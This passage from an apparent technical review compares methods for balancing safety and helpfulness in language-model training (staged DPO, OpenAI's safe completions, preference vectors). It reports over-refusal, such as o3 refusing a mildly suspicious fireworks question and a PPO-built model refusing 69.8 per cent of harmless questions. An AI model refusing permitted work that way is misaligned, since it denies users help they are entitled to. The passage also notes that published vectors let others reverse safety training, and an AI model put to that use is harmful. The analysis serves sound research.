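| Model | Safety kept, $\beta$ = 0.05 | Safety kept, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Helpfulness kept, $\beta$ = 0.05 | Helpfulness kept, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
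| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% | −10% | −21% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% | 24% | 27% |
| Phi 4 14B | 76% | 78% | 40% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% | −12% | 1% |
| Average | 84% | 84% | 11% | 4% |

On average, 84 per cent of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training at both settings of $\beta$, while almost none of the helpfulness gain survived safety training. The penalty for moving away from the reference model can't explain this difference. It applied equally in both stages, yet the first stage of safety training moved the models much further than the later helpfulness training.

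Another possible explanation is that the helpfulness training was weak. If it hardly changed the model, it would leave earlier safety training intact, and its own effects would be lost in later safety training, which is the pattern in the table. Plaut doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out. Repeating the second stage with more helpfulness pairs, or for longer, would help to settle it. Until then, the 84 per cent figure is better treated as a result of these particular training runs than as an estimate for safety training in general.

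The setting is also very different from chat. In most chat studies, safety means refusing harmful requests, and later training can erode it even when the new data are harmless. The same formula gives only about 44 per cent for the ordinary DPO runs in the MORA experiments, though those runs may not have used identical data. In ToolEmu, refusing is seldom the right response. An agent that refuses to send firefighters to a burning building is both unhelpful and unsafe. Checking a patient's record before acting serves both goals, so helpfulness training is less likely to remove the habit. Plaut suggests that safety persisted because of a similar overlap between the goals.

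### One declining line, and a gap in the pairs

Across all the training runs, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to one declining straight line, which accounts for 77 per cent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on the combined pairs produced another point on that line, so it did only about as well as choosing at random between a safety-trained model and a helpfulness-trained one.

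Better strategies for balancing safety and helpfulness existed. One of the judges scored GPT-5.1, one of the 27 models that supplied attempts, at 2.48 for helpfulness and 2.19 for safety, while Phi 4 scored 2.16 and 1.28. The smaller models should have learned something from attempts like GPT-5.1's through the combined pairs. Plaut points out that there were few such pairs, and made up for this only partly by training on them three times.

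The rule for selecting the combined pairs may be a bigger problem than their number. An ideal attempt scores 3 for both safety and helpfulness, so it averages 3. An unsafe attempt that completes the task scores at most 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, so it averages 1.5 to 2. A total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, which also averages 1.5. The rule requires a gap of at least 2 points between the averages, so it excludes pairs that compare an ideal attempt with either of these. The remaining rejected attempts, such as failed attempts to do something unsafe, average 1 or less. The model was therefore never trained to prefer an ideal attempt to either an unsafe but successful attempt or a total refusal, the two failures that define the trade-off.

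A better rule would require the preferred attempt to be at least as good on both measures and at least 2 points better on one. The labelling example applies the same idea by ranking an explained refusal above both a bare refusal and a dangerous answer. Nobody knows whether such pairs would have moved the models off the line, but without them, the line is weak evidence for a limit that no training could overcome.

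### Rewarding the most helpful safe response

OpenAI changed what counts as a good response. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training depends too much on guessing the user's intent. They asked OpenAI's o3 model the same technical question about igniting fireworks material in two ways. It answered the neutral version in full but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

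Their alternative, safe completions, judges the response instead of the request. The model first learns by SFT to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r = h \times s$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a serious violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high $h$ either by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. With some invented scores for a borderline request, the product compares with an equally weighted average as follows.

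| Response | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Answer with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| General answer without operational detail | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With the product, no amount of help makes up for a serious violation. A bare refusal also earns very little, so training strongly favors finding a better response. However, a refusal with an $h$ of exactly zero earns no more than a dangerous answer, so the method relies on giving refusals credit for the indirect help they offer.

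Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways as well. Three to five people judged the responses to each of 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
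|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental models | Responses judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| | Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| Released models | Responses judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| | Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The rest of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. The share of responses that people rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the experimental pair and by half in the released pair. When the judges considered safety and helpfulness together, they also preferred the models trained on safe completions.

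The experimental pair is the better evidence, since only the safety training changed. It looks like a real Pareto improvement, but not on every kind of prompt. In a larger test with an automatic judge, the new model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. The automatic helpfulness scale also favours the method, because it gives a hard refusal the lowest score, 1 out of 4, and concrete alternatives a 3. A model that learns to offer alternatives is therefore almost certain to score higher on malicious prompts. The human judges didn't use this scale and still found the responses more helpful.

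The newer models' unsafe responses tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking.

Safe completions use reinforcement learning, but the same scoring method can be used to label preference pairs. A developer can sample several responses, score each for safety and helpfulness, and prefer the one with the highest product of the two scores. The safety scale needs to include zero. In the labelling example, where scores ran from 1 to 10, the bare refusal has a product of 27 and the dangerous answer 36, so the dangerous answer would be preferred. If every unsafe response gets a safety score of zero, the order is the same as when responses are ranked by safety first.

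For prompts that could serve good or bad purposes, it would be useful to have one pair that ranks a general answer above a detailed, dangerous one and another that ranks the same general answer above a bare refusal. DPO can only use partial answers that have already been generated, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning can come across good ones during training. An ordinary pair also doesn't record how bad the unsafe response is. SafeDPO's offset could perhaps do this if it were larger for more severe harm, but this is untested.

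### Adjusting the balance after training

All of these methods fix the balance during training. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, instead add and subtract the parameters of finished models, which takes seconds. From one fine-tuned model, they train four new ones with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. One learns to be helpful and another to be harmless. The other two train on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so they learn to be unhelpful and harmful. Subtracting each opposite gives two preference vectors, which they add to the fine-tuned model:

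$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_1\,(\theta_{\text{helpful}} - \theta_{\text{unhelpful}}) + \eta_2\,(\theta_{\text{harmless}} - \theta_{\text{harmful}})$$

The weights $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally 1. A developer can change either without further training, and so get a range of trade-offs between safety and helpfulness from the same four models.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. Reward Soup averages the parameters of two RLHF models, one trained for each goal.

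| Method | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Harmlessness (out of 10) | Refusal of harmless questions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% | 1 hour |
| DPO with safety-first labels | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |

Preference vectors gave the most helpful model and a good compromise overall, but each of the other methods did better on at least one of the three measures. The two RLHF methods were more harmless, and the two quick DPO methods refused fewer harmless questions. In a small human evaluation, people preferred the preference-vector responses in 77.5 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 52.2 per cent on harmlessness. The figures for Safe RLHF were 31.8 per cent on helpfulness and 55.0 per cent on harmlessness.

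Changing the weights moved both scores fairly smoothly. The two vectors pointed partly in the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.34 and 0.40, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Liang and colleagues say this is why the goals interfered so little. The similarity probably also reflects the dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where a response that redirects the user often counts as both safe and helpful. A dataset that equated helpfulness with compliance might well produce opposing vectors.

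A difference in vector length weakens the case for training the two "bad" models. Adding only the changes from the two "good" models gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmlessness score of 1.27 on a separate preference model, and also subtracting the changes from the bad ones raised it to 3.25. But the good and bad models moved in roughly opposite directions from the starting model, so subtracting one from the other also makes the vector longer. If the good and bad changes are equally long, the reported similarity of −0.71 makes the helpfulness vector about 1.85 times as long as the good change alone. A fair comparison would have given the good-only version larger weights.

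The method has other limits. When Liang and colleagues built the vectors from PPO-trained models, scores for helpfulness and harmlessness rose, but the model refused 69.8 per cent of harmless questions, up from 10.1 per cent. Adding two more vectors, for honesty and for supportive counselling, lowered a smaller model's scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness. A negative weight on harmlessness also makes the model more harmful, so if a developer publishes the vectors, others can easily reverse the safety training.

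### Is the trade-off inherent?

One view is that a safer model has to be less helpful. The other is that most of the loss in helpfulness comes from poor data and from definitions of safety that treat refusal as the only safe response.

The best experimental evidence for an inherent trade-off comes from Plaut's study, where helpfulness fell as safety rose. This pattern held across four models and every order of training, on requests that an agent could have handled both safely and well. Safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated in the training pairs, so the judges' scoring alone doesn't explain the pattern. On XSTest, SafeDPO gave no unsafe responses to harmful prompts but refused many more harmless ones than SACPO did, which also suggests a trade-off.

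There is also an argument that doesn't depend on any experiment. People with good and bad intentions can send exactly the same prompt. Suppose a share $p$ of them mean harm, and a full answer brings a benefit $b$ to each of the others but does damage $c$ through each person who means harm. Answering is better than refusing only if $(1-p)\,b > p\,c$, which means

$$p < \frac{b}{b + c}$$

If answering someone who means harm does 99 times as much damage as answering a legitimate user does good, the model should answer only when fewer than 1 in 100 of the people sending the prompt mean harm. At 5 in 100 it should refuse, which leaves 95 legitimate users without an answer. Better training can't avoid this, because nothing in the prompt shows which senders mean harm.

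The strongest evidence that safety and helpfulness need not trade off is OpenAI's controlled comparison, in which a different standard for good responses made a model much more helpful and, if anything, safer. In the MORA experiments, using prompts that combined a harmful and a harmless request improved both measures on ordinary benchmarks. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, the first 20,000 safety examples barely reduced helpfulness. GPT-5.1's attempts in Plaut's data show that the trade-off line was a limit of those training runs, not of the tasks.

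The argument about intentions also assumes that the model must either answer in full or refuse. Suppose a general answer keeps 60 per cent of the benefit but only 5 per cent of the damage. If 5 in 100 people mean harm and the damage is 99 times the benefit $b$, a full answer is worth $-4b$ per request on average, a refusal is worth 0, and the general answer is worth about $+0.3b$. A general answer can therefore be better than both, even without any more information about the user.

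The second view probably explains most of the helpfulness losses in published experiments. Many of the datasets lacked useful partial answers or harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and many of the studies didn't measure over-refusal at all. A developer who sees helpfulness fall should look for those gaps before concluding that safety requires the loss. Developers will still have to choose between safety and helpfulness on some prompts, especially where even a general answer could do serious damage. That choice depends on how many people mean harm and how much damage they could do. Preference pairs contain no information about the number of people and very little about the damage.
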